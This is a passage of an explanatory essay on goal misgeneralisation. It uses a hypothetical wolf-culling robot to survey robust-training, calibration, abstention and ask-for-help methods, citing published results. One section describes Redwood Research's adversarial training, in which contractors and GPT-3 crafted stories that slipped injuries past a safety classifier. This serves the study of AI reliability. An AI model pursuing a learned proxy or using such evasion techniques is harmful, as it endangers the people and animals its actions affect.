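The evidence from the Felixer partly supports both sides. It shows that a machine can be more selective than the cruder method it replaces, but people established this by running the Felixer unarmed for weeks among the animals it would meet. Armies would find that hard to copy, because they can't run a trial among enemy soldiers and civilians before a battle, and the enemy can deliberately change its appearance.

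A ban on weapons that target people would also fail to prevent some of the deaths that mistaken categories cause. The Patriot was defending against missiles when it killed the crew of the Tornado, so such a ban would not have covered it. The ICRC's proposed limits on how people use and supervise other autonomous weapons are more relevant to that case, but they would have helped only if the Patriot's operators had enough time and information to question the label it gave the aircraft.

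## Can training make a system learn the intended category?

The obvious remedy for a classifier that relies on snow is to train it on pictures of wolves on grass and dogs on snow. These pictures are counterexamples, cases where the proxy feature gives the wrong answer. Most of the more elaborate training methods make better use of a few counterexamples or help people find more of them. These methods can work well, but each requires its makers to know or supply something in advance.

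### How many counterexamples are enough?

In the earlier set of 10,000 wolves and 10,000 dogs, snow was right 95% of the time and body shape 92%, so the best guess depended only on snow. Suppose the makers add 330 wolves on grass and 330 dogs on snow, which is only about 3% more photographs. Snow is then right for 9,500 of the 10,330 animals of each species, or just under 92%. Body shape is now the better cue, so the best guess for a dog-shaped animal on snow changes from "wolf" to "dog".

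But the probability that the dog-shaped animal is a wolf falls only from 62% to just under 50%. To bring it down to 8%, the makers would have to add about 9,000 pictures of each kind, until half the wolves and half the dogs stood on snow. So a few counterexamples can change the classifier's answer even though it still relies heavily on snow.

A few counterexamples can sometimes greatly improve a trained agent's behaviour too, as moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels did. The harder problem is knowing which counterexamples to collect. The photographs of wolves may also have tended to be taken at dusk, from a low camera or at a certain distance, or to show an animal without a collar. If 20 such features can each take two values, there are more than a million combinations. That count leaves out any feature nobody anticipated, such as the brown patch in the middle of the frame in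 the Utrecht project.

Makers can reduce a classifier's reliance on some proxies by altering the training pictures at random, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring them. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features, because a classifier can't rely on anything that keeps changing while the label stays the same. The paper adds that this helps with a proxy only if "the practitioner is lucky" and alters the right feature.

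### Training for the worst group

Suppose the makers already know that snow is the problem. They can sort their photographs into four groups: wolves on snow, wolves on grass, dogs on snow and dogs on grass. Ordinary training looks for the network settings, θ, that minimise the average loss over all the photographs, where the loss measures how far an answer is from the correct label. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

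minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training photographs in group g.

In the original two-cue example, the snow rule misclassifies 5% of all the animals, including every dog on snow. The body-shape rule misclassifies 8% of the animals in each of the four groups. Ordinary training favours the snow rule because its overall error is lower. Group DRO favours the body-shape rule because its worst-group error is 8%, compared with 100% for the snow rule.

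In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested the method on a dataset called Waterbirds. They placed photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, usually matching the bird to its habitat. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land.

An ordinary network learned to label every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in its worst group. It had apparently memorised many of the counterexamples without learning from them what a waterbird looks like.

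Group DRO has difficulty with a network that can memorise its training images. Once the network gets them all right, the loss in every group is close to zero, and the method has little left to improve. The researchers therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every image perfectly.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
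|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty made ordinary training much worse for the rare group. The network could no longer fit every training image, and misclassifying a few waterbirds on land raised the average loss only a little. The adjustment in the last row adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant that the researchers tune. This gives priority to small groups, whose training accuracy is less likely to carry over to new images.

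A simpler method, showing the network all four groups equally often, did nearly as well on the birds. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method more thoroughly, the simpler one reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. On a language task, however, the simpler method scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

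To use group DRO, the makers have to name the proxy in advance and record the group of every training photograph, though the robot doesn't need this information on the farm. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), group DRO reached 83% accuracy on the rare Waterbirds groups with complete records, but with partial records it did no better than ordinary training. A version designed for partial records scored 21 percentage points higher than standard group DRO did with partial records, but still 18 points below the result with complete records.

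### Looking for what stays the same from place to place

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that does not require anyone to name the proxy. It needs training data from several environments, such as different valleys, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

The method divides the classifier into two parts. The first, φ, turns a picture into features, and the second, w, turns the features into an answer. With R_e standing for the average loss in environment e, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective as:

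minimise over φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other second part would give a lower loss with the same φ

Suppose the makers have photographs from two valleys, each with equal numbers of wolves and dogs. In the first valley, 95% of the wolves and 5% of the dogs stand on snow. In the second, the figures are 70% and 30%. An animal on snow is a wolf 95% of the time in the first valley and 70% of the time in the second, so no single way of using snow is best in both. A wolf-shaped animal is a wolf 92% of the time in either valley. The condition therefore excludes snow and allows body shape.

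If snow predicted wolves correctly 95% of the time in both valleys, it would pass the test as well as body shape does. The makers therefore need environments in which the proxy's reliability differs, even if they can't identify the proxy. They also have to account for the base rate of wolves. If only a tenth of the animals in the second valley were wolves, an animal with a wolf's shape would be a wolf only 56% of the time there, and body shape would fail the test too. Balancing the numbers of wolves and dogs in each valley would avoid this.

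The condition is hard to enforce in a large network, so in practice researchers replace it with a penalty. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) gives this version, in which h is the whole classifier:

minimise over h: Σ_e [R_e(h) + α · (rate of change of R_e(t·h) with t, at t = 1)²]

The number t scales all the classifier's outputs. If a small change in t would reduce the loss in one valley, the classifier is not yet the best one for that valley, and the penalty grows. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. The mathematical results that support the penalty apply to linear classifiers under certain technical conditions, which a network that recognises wolves would not meet.

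### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

By 2020, researchers had published many methods of this kind, usually reporting that they beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the comparisons were uneven, so they built a common test, DomainBed. They used it to compare nine methods on seven image collections, training 45,900 networks in all. Each collection contained several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, or images from different camera locations. They held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the others.

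Ordinary training was right 67.0% of the time on average in the held-out domains. Invariant risk minimisation scored 66.0%, group DRO 65.5% and the best of the nine methods 67.2%. On the wildlife pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ordinary training scored 47.2%, invariant risk minimisation 47.9% and group DRO 47.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of ordinary training to a larger network, random alterations to the pictures and careful tuning, which it often lacked in earlier comparisons.

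This is consistent with the Waterbirds result. In Waterbirds, the researchers knew each image's background, and all four groups appeared in training. In DomainBed, each group was a whole domain, and the test domain was missing from training. Group DRO can protect dogs on snow if the training set includes some, but that is little reason to expect it to improve results in a valley the makers have never photographed.

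Choosing a method's settings is a further obstacle. One of the seven collections contains coloured handwritten digits, and the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another. When the researchers chose each method's settings using pictures from the training domains, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used pictures from the test domain instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. On this collection, invariant risk minimisation did better than ordinary training only when the researchers chose the settings using pictures from the domain where the method would be used.

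These figures date from 2020, and the networks were small by 2026 standards, so they don't establish how the methods would rank on current models. A good question for a buyer to ask about any special training method is still how much it improves on well-tuned ordinary training in new places. In a 2025 comparison in reinforcement learning, the special methods had a clearer advantage.

### Training where the regret is largest

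Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the average score over a fixed mix of training levels, with training based on regret. The regret of a policy π in a scene s is the gap between the best possible score there and the policy's own:

G(π; s) = max over π′ of V(π′; s) − V(π; s)

V(π; s) is the average score that policy π earns in scene s. The goal of minimax regret is to find the policy whose highest regret, across all mixes of scenes, is as low as possible.

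Suppose that 1% of the robot's training scenes show dogs on snow, and the other 99% show wolves on snow or dogs on grass. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. One policy shoots any animal on snow. Another judges every animal by its anatomy and makes a mistake 2% of the time. In January, half the animals are wolves, half are dogs, and all of them are on snow.

| | Shoots what stands on snow | Judges by anatomy |
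|---|---|---|
| Average score in training | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Regret in the ordinary scenes | 0 | 0.02 |
| Regret with a dog on snow | 1 | 0.02 |
| Average score in January | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Training for the highest average would favour the first policy, because its failures are too rare to outweigh the second policy's occasional mistakes. Minimax regret favours the second policy, because its worst regret is 0.02 and the first policy's is 1. That comparison doesn't depend on how rarely a dog stood on snow in training.

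Minimising regret also differs from maximising the worst score. Suppose some training scenes showed a wolf beyond the rifle's range, so that every policy scored 0 in them. All policies would then have the same worst score, and maximising it would not discourage the robot from shooting dogs on snow. But every policy would have zero regret in those scenes, because none could do better, so minimax regret would still favour the policy that spares the dogs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that training to maximise the worst score can produce goal misgeneralisation when the best possible score on some levels is low.

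Their first theorem shows that training on average scores can leave an agent pursuing a proxy instead of the intended goal. If the two goals conflict in a share β of the scenes the agent meets in use, and pursuing the proxy lowers its score by more than C in each of those scenes, its average score can fall more than βC below the best possible average.

The second theorem provides a guarantee for minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score in use is within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of scenes. A policy that can tell which scene it is in could, in principle, do the best thing in every scene, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε in any scene, and therefore at most ε on average.

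The guarantee has several conditions:

- The scenes met in use must be among those that training can produce.
- The reward must be correct in the rare scenes as well as the common ones.
- The policy must be able to observe which scene it is in. If it can't, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.
- Some procedure, called the adversary, must find the mix of scenes with the most regret. If it finds only a nearly worst mix, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

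The makers don't have to know what the proxy is, because the adversary searches for any scene in which the agent does badly. But they need a simulator that can put a husky on a snowy path, and a reward that counts shooting the husky as a mistake.

The experiments used two practical adversaries. The simpler one keeps a store of levels with high regret, trains the agent on them and regularly samples new levels to see whether any belong in the store. The more advanced one also makes small random changes to stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible score in each level. The researchers tried using the highest score the agent had reached in the level, and also an exact figure calculated from the level's layout.

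The experiments tested the methods in three simulated mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, a mouse used keys to open chests. Most training levels in that maze had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Across the experiments, the proxy conflicted with the intended goal in zero to 10% of training levels, with a separate comparison at 100%.

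Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation in the corner and key mazes until the share reached about 10%. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent it. In the corner maze, 1% was enough for every version of regret-based training, and some succeeded with less. Training with the most advanced adversary, given the exact best scores, was highly robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

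The failures came from the practical adversaries' limits:

- When conflicting levels were very rare, the simpler adversary seldom came across one to store. When there were none, it had nothing to find.
- The more advanced adversary could overcome even a share of zero, but only if its random changes were able to create a conflicting level, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.
- In the key maze, the more advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own record. An agent rarely does well by luck in a level with only three chests, so its record there was too low, and the level seemed to hold little regret.

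The last failure would matter most on a farm. A maze is simple enough for a program to calculate the best possible score, but nobody can do that for a hillside with sheep, dogs and weather. If the robot had never handled a snowy scene well, an estimate based on its own record would give little sign that it could do better.

### Paying people to find the failures

In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that a system gets wrong, and the developers add those inputs to the training data. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to use this method to build a system that would continue stories without ever injuring a character.

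One language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, judged whether the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The classifier first learned from 166,210 story fragments that contractors had labelled, about 10% of them as injurious. The team then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This added 1,492 fragments to the training data.
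2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the team kept the versions that still got past the classifier. After contractors had labelled these, they added 12,514 fragments.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 fragments.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary fragment for every new one they added, so each version of the classifier trained on the same number of fragments.

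| | Before the three rounds | After the three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

After the training, it was about twice as hard to find failures on purpose, but the classifier missed injuries in random stories just as often as before. The miss rate was already under 0.1%, and a sample of about 100,000 fragments was too small to detect a modest improvement. The training may also have taught the classifier to recognise the style of the attacks more than injuries in general.

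Much of the reliability came from an extremely cautious threshold. The final system discarded any sentence that scored above 0.18%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. This barely affected story quality, because the first model could always generate another sentence. An equally cautious robot might spare a quarter of the wolves, and the farmer would not get a second chance at each one.

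The attacks that still worked tended to be less blatant. In the worst of ten that contractors found against the original classifier, the new sentence revealed that a character had only one hand left. In the worst of ten against the final version, a dead character met her mother in the afterlife, and the new sentence added that her father was there too, implying that he had also died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they got much more direct descriptions of injury past the final classifier. The contractors had tended to submit borderline cases, so the training data included too few of the worst attacks.

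Ziegler and colleagues think their classifier, which was small even for 2022, made many of its remaining errors because it did not understand the stories well enough. Those would be capability failures, and a larger model would probably make fewer of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to remove rare errors than about how to correct a wrong goal.

Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy beforehand. Contractors could edit pictures of dogs until the classifier labelled them as wolves, and they would probably discover quickly that it relies on snow. But the makers would have to define the failure clearly enough for the contractors to recognise it, and would learn only about the kinds of picture that someone thought to try.

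### Letting a language model judge the behaviour

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so a language model might do some of their work. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tried this with the simulated mouse that learned to run to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese. They used GPT-4 Turbo, which later models have long since surpassed.

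The researchers trained the mouse for two thirds of the planned time, then paused and gave GPT-4 a description of the task and a sample of the mouse's runs. They asked what might go wrong in other mazes. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4's answer included the fact that the cheese was always in the same place, usually alongside other possible problems, such as larger mazes or moving walls.

Next, they put the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and recorded 158 runs. GPT-4 compared about 1,800 pairs of runs and chose the better one in each. It chose the run shown second in 56% of the pairs, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model, a program that predicts such preferences. They used its scores in place of the original reward for the rest of the mouse's training, which took place in the original kind of maze.

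The result depended on how much the cheese's position had varied in those original mazes. The researchers tried ten sizes for the region around the corner in which the cheese could appear. GPT-4's feedback improved the mouse's performance in new mazes at seven of the ten sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, because the reward model penalised running to an empty corner and the corner was never empty. The method therefore still needed some counterexamples in the mouse's own training.

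GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, even though it solved only 10% of the mazes it tried. This is promising for tasks that are easier to check than to do, but a judge with a 23% error rate would be too unreliable to guide an armed robot.

The researchers also told GPT-4 that the mouse should reach the cheese and should be able to do so in other environments, and their text map of each maze marked the cheese with its own number. GPT-4 therefore didn't have to work out the intended goal or recognise the cheese in a picture. The wolf robot's makers would likewise have to explain that dogs must live and describe each scene accurately. If they took the description from the robot's own classifier, a dog shot on a snowy path would be described as a wolf, and the language model would approve of the shooting.

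## Can a system notice an unfamiliar case and hold fire?

Training on counterexamples protects the husky only if someone thought to include dogs on snow. In cases nobody anticipated, the robot would need to detect that its label may be wrong, and then hold fire or ask a person. Researchers call this abstention. The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the score is low. Given the farmer's costs, the firing threshold is 0.99, but this threshold protects the dog only if, in January, a score of 0.99 still means a 99% chance that the animal is a wolf.

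### Scores that go wrong in the snow

In the earlier set of 10,000 wolves and 10,000 dogs, snow was right 95% of the time and body shape 92%. A classifier that used both cues as well as possible would be perfectly calibrated on those photographs. If all 20,000 animals then stood on snow, its scores would stay the same but their meaning would change:

| Animal on snow | Score for wolf | Share that were wolves in training | Share that are wolves in January |
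|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf-shaped | 0.995 | 99.5% | 92% |
| Dog-shaped | 0.62 | 62% | 8% |

A husky that happens to look wolf-shaped scores 0.995, so the robot shoots it despite the strict threshold.

Researchers usually measure such gaps with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

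ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) × |accuracy_j − confidence_j|

Here n_j is the number of predictions in group j and n is the total. In the example, the ECE is 0 in training. It rises to about 0.31 in January, because the gap is then 0.075 for half the animals and 0.54 for the other half.

A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds behind every score by one constant, T, which the makers choose using held-back photographs. It can't fix January's scores. Setting T to 2.2 would lower 0.995 to the correct 0.92, but it would lower 0.62 only to 0.56 instead of the correct 0.08. The makers wouldn't choose 2.2 anyway, because the scores are already right on the held-back photographs.

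Measurements on real networks are more mixed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that calibration gets worse under a shift even where accuracy partly holds up. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compares three older image networks with three newer ones on ImageNet, a large collection of web pictures, and on 97 altered or newly collected versions of it, some with simulated fog, snow or frost. On a new set of images collected by the original procedure, the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

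The newer networks improved partly because two errors cancelled out. They were underconfident on familiar pictures, and the shift raised their confidence relative to their accuracy. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand could therefore make their calibration worse after the shift. For EVA, one of the newer networks, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than with no correction at the two most severe levels of simulated damage.

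The robot's makers could not count on the newer networks' advantage. When Hekler and colleagues retrained networks on 10,015 pictures of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error under simulated shifts, in both new and old designs. The researchers attribute the earlier robustness to training on vast numbers of similar pictures. The robot's makers would be in much the same position as these researchers if they adapted a general network to a few thousand photographs of wolves and dogs.

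Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including wildlife cameras in new places. Networks adapted from large pre-trained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging three networks helped further. For single networks, including unrelated pictures of textures when adjusting the scores also helped, at about one for every ten ordinary pictures. But improving calibration after a shift often worsened it on unshifted data.

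*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most rival methods at every level of simulated image damage on two datasets of small images. This is encouraging, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods designed to handle shifts in the data did not necessarily beat simpler ones when the shifts were real.

### Comparing a case with the training data

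The makers could add a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs instead of relying on the classifier's score. One method, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map the training pictures into as small a sphere as possible, then flags any new picture that lands too far from the centre. The makers choose the cutoff distance. If they set it so that 5% of the training pictures fall outside, for example, the robot would ask about one ordinary animal in 20, even if nothing had changed since training.

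A husky on snow is a hard case for such a detector because the training photographs contain plenty of dogs and snow, and only the combination is rare. A new tractor might land much further from the centre, but the robot would not have shot it anyway.

The features the detector uses also matter. If it relies on the classifier's internal features, and those mostly record snow, the husky will look like a wolf to the detector too. The shortcut that causes the wrong label can therefore also stop the detector from flagging the husky as unfamiliar. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) links overconfident errors after a shift in the data to shortcuts of this kind, such as identifying a vehicle by image noise instead of its shape.

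### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the single label with a set of labels and limits how often the set leaves out the right one. Suppose the makers accept an error rate of 1% and have 999 labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on:

1. For each photograph, they subtract the score of the correct label from 1. A large result means that the classifier did badly.
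2. They sort the 999 results and take the 990th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with n photographs and an error rate of α, they take the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For each new animal, the set includes every label for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the cutoff.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any classifier, however bad, because the new picture is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 results, and so has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. This assumes that the new picture and the held-back ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A picture taken in January, when every animal stands on snow, breaks that assumption.

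In the two-cue example, the cutoff is 0.62, so the set includes every label that scores at least 0.38. A dog-shaped animal on snow scores 0.62 for wolf and 0.38 for dog, so its set is {wolf, dog}. If the robot fires only when the set is {wolf}, it spares all such animals, including 92% of the dogs on snow. The other 8% of those dogs are wolf-shaped and get the set {wolf}, so the robot shoots them. With equal numbers of wolves and dogs, the set is wrong for 4% of January's animals instead of the target 1%.

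The error rate for dogs on snow was also 8% in training. The guarantee applies to the average over all the animals, and those dogs were too rare to affect it much. They become common when it snows in January. The makers could calculate a separate cutoff for each group, but they would first have to know that snow mattered.

Conformal prediction gives no warning when a proxy perfectly predicts the label in training. If every wolf and no dog had stood on snow, as in the husky experiment, a classifier that relied on snow could be right about every held-back photograph. The cutoff would be close to zero, and every husky on snow would get the single label "wolf".

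### Asking when two rules disagree

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the rules that fit the training data and deferring to people where the rules disagree. In practice, this means training a group of classifiers, called an ensemble. Ordinary classifiers may all learn to detect snow, so the robot's makers would do better to use ACE, which trains the classifiers to disagree. If this produced a snow classifier and a shape classifier, the robot would fire only if both returned "wolf" and would ask a person if they differed.

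When the husky trots down the path, the snow classifier returns "wolf" and the shape classifier returns "dog". The robot holds fire and sends the picture to the farmer, who answers "dog". If shape defines the category and the shape classifier is right 92% of the time, the chance of that answer was 92%. If snow defines it and the snow classifier is right 95% of the time, the chance was only 5%. One such reply therefore multiplies the odds of shape over snow by about 18, and two independent replies multiply them by about 340.

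Until the makers act on the replies, the robot will ask very often. With 1,000 animals, of which 10 are wolves, the averages are:

| | January, all on snow | July, no snow |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 9.2 wolves, 79.2 dogs | Never |
| Asks | 0.8 wolves, 910.8 dogs | 9.2 wolves, 79.2 dogs |
| Holds fire without asking | Never | 0.8 wolves, 910.8 dogs |

In January the snow classifier labels every animal a wolf, so only the shape classifier can prevent a shot, and the robot kills 79 dogs that the shape classifier mistakes for wolves. In July the snow classifier labels no animal a wolf, so the robot never fires without permission. Dropping the snow classifier after a few replies would end the queries, but the shape classifier would still make the same mistakes.

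### Treating the written reward as evidence

A planning robot can consider several possible rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but not in others.

They write the reward for a course of action as w·φ, where φ (phi) counts its features, such as steps on grass, and w gives each feature a weight. The probability that w is the true set of weights, given the reward the designers wrote, is

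P(w | written reward) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Here φ̃ is the average count of each feature when a robot follows the written reward in the training world, and P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. β is larger if the designers are better at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward they could have written. A set of weights is therefore more probable if the written reward leads to good behaviour, judged by those weights, compared with the other rewards the designers could have written.

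If the training world contains no lava, every course of action there has a lava count of zero. The weight on lava then cancels out of the fraction, so the written reward gives no information about whether lava is harmless or disastrous.

The robot next draws a sample of weights from this distribution and chooses the path with the best worst case:

maximise over paths: Σ_s min over sampled w of w·φ(s)

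At each step s, the robot uses whichever sampled weights give the lowest reward. If it averaged the rewards instead, it would act exactly as if it were certain of the average weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map had 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava when each type of terrain had its own feature.

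In a second test, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of terrain in training. On the test map, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target on which both readings matched. The wolf robot could treat snow and shape like the two sensor readings. Suppose all the likely rewards give 10 points for shooting a wolf-shaped animal on snow, but range from 10 to −10 for shooting a dog-shaped one on snow. If holding fire scores 0 under every reward, a cautious robot spares the husky.

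A harder version gave the robot no lava feature, only 50 numbers that varied with the terrain. Inverse reward design still helped, but less when the designer had first built a classifier for dirt, grass and target and based the reward on its labels. With many squares of lava, the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one of them "target". The wolf robot's planner has the same weakness, because uncertainty about the reward for shooting dogs can't protect the husky once the classifier has labelled it "wolf".

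Planning for the worst case also depends on what the robot compares each reward with. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one option, comparing each situation with a set of baseline features. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot stays where it is, which suits a robot with a rifle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results using the average behaviour in training as the baseline, and expect the right choice to vary from task to task. Their robot also avoids unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold on unfamiliar ground, so they recommend using its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

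### Agents that ask too late

An agent that can ask for help still needs to ask at the right moment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues studied this in the coin game, CoinRun, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained an ordinary agent with the coin at the far right, and a mentor with the coin in random places. In 1,000 test levels, the agent could ask the mentor to choose its next move.

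The researchers tried five rules that made the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next move. All five improved its results, even when it rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after running past the coin, and seldom when it came across the coin, so a robot with the same fault would shoot the husky before asking about it.

Deep SVDD did only slightly better than these rules when it used the raw picture, in which the coin is a few pixels. It did better when it used the agent's internal features, but its requests were unrelated to the coin. An agent that asked at random did about as well as the version with Deep SVDD and significantly better than the five rules, probably because random requests also come early in a level.

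To find out what had gone wrong, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The system that received the raw picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges. The agent's internal features apparently did not record the coin, because training had never required the agent to detect it. If a robot has learned only to detect snow, its internal features may likewise contain nothing about the dog that could prompt it to ask for help.

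*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control in 19 simulated environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did well. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. The researchers also found it useful to choose between methods before deployment by testing them on a half-trained agent, with the fully trained agent acting as the expert. However, the experts in the study were all programs, which are always available and never get tired.

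In theory, an agent can learn when to ask for help, but only under certain conditions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) calculate an agent's overall chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake by multiplying its chances at each step, because one such mistake is enough for it to fail. A robot with a 99.9% chance of avoiding one at each encounter has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters. They also prove that, in the worst case, any agent either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor it asks could always avoid one.

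The agent can escape this dilemma if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and advice about one case carries over to similar cases. Both the share of cases in which it asks and the risk it adds to the mentor's own can then shrink towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), also relies on similarity. Its agent acts by itself when a situation is close to relevant ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. The assumption that advice carries over to similar cases is harder to rely on with wolves and huskies, because two very similar pictures can call for opposite actions.

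### What does caution cost?

In the January example, the robot sends about 912 pictures for every 1,000 animals. At a minute each, the farmer would spend about 15 hours answering them and find, on average, less than one wolf. Danesh and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to each request, but they note that the real burden may vary with the time and the situation. A farmer asleep at 3 a.m. may not answer, so the robot needs a safe default, which for a rifle is to hold fire.

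A human reviewer can also start approving shots out of habit. Suppose a person had to approve each shot by the earlier robot, which fired at 9.5 wolves and 19.8 dogs among 1,000 animals. A reviewer who studies every picture and recognises 90% of the dogs lets two dogs die. If the same reviewer approves four shots in five without looking, 16 dogs die. The Uber operator's inattention suggests that this habit is more likely to form if the robot is usually right.

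The reviewer needs information that the robot's mistake has not affected. The makers could show the picture without the robot's label and add a view from a second camera, or include pictures of known dogs to test whether the reviewer is paying attention. A careful reviewer may still misjudge a blurred husky, but would not simply be repeating the classifier's decision.

Shah and colleagues warn that a system may become too conservative if it acts only when all its rules agree. Suppose each rule is a classifier with an independent 5% chance of missing a real wolf. Ten classifiers will agree on only 60% of wolves, and 50 will agree on only 8%. The makers could average the classifiers' scores instead, but the result then depends on the weight they give each classifier in advance. If the snow classifier scores the husky at 0.95 and the shape classifier scores it at 0.08, the average exceeds 0.5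 whenever the snow classifier gets more than 48% of the weight.

The warning is most serious for machines that have no safe default, such as a car that must either brake or keep going. It matters less for the wolf robot, which can safely hold fire. If requiring ten classifiers to agree spares four wolves out of ten, the farmer's loss is about a twenty-fifth of the loss from one dead dog, and the robot can still sound a siren whenever the classifiers disagree. But an ensemble of 50 would spare nearly every wolf, which would make the rifle almost useless. To find out where their robot falls between these two cases, the makers could run it unarmed on the farm for a few weeks, as Felixer users do, and count how often it would have fired, asked or held back.

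## Do more capable systems make the danger smaller?

A company building the wolf robot in 2026 could start from a large vision-language model instead of a few thousand photographs. Such a model has learned from an enormous number of pictures and texts and can answer questions about what a camera shows. There are good reasons to expect this robot to spare the husky. Its training pictures include wolves in forests, zoos and deserts, so the rule "an animal on snow is a wolf" no longer fits them. The model can list the differences between a husky and a wolf, and the farmer can tell it in plain words to leave dogs alone.

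Tests from 2025 and 2026 support only part of this argument. Large models have the relevant knowledge more often than small ones, but their answers and movements do not always depend on it.

### Do large models still rely on the background?

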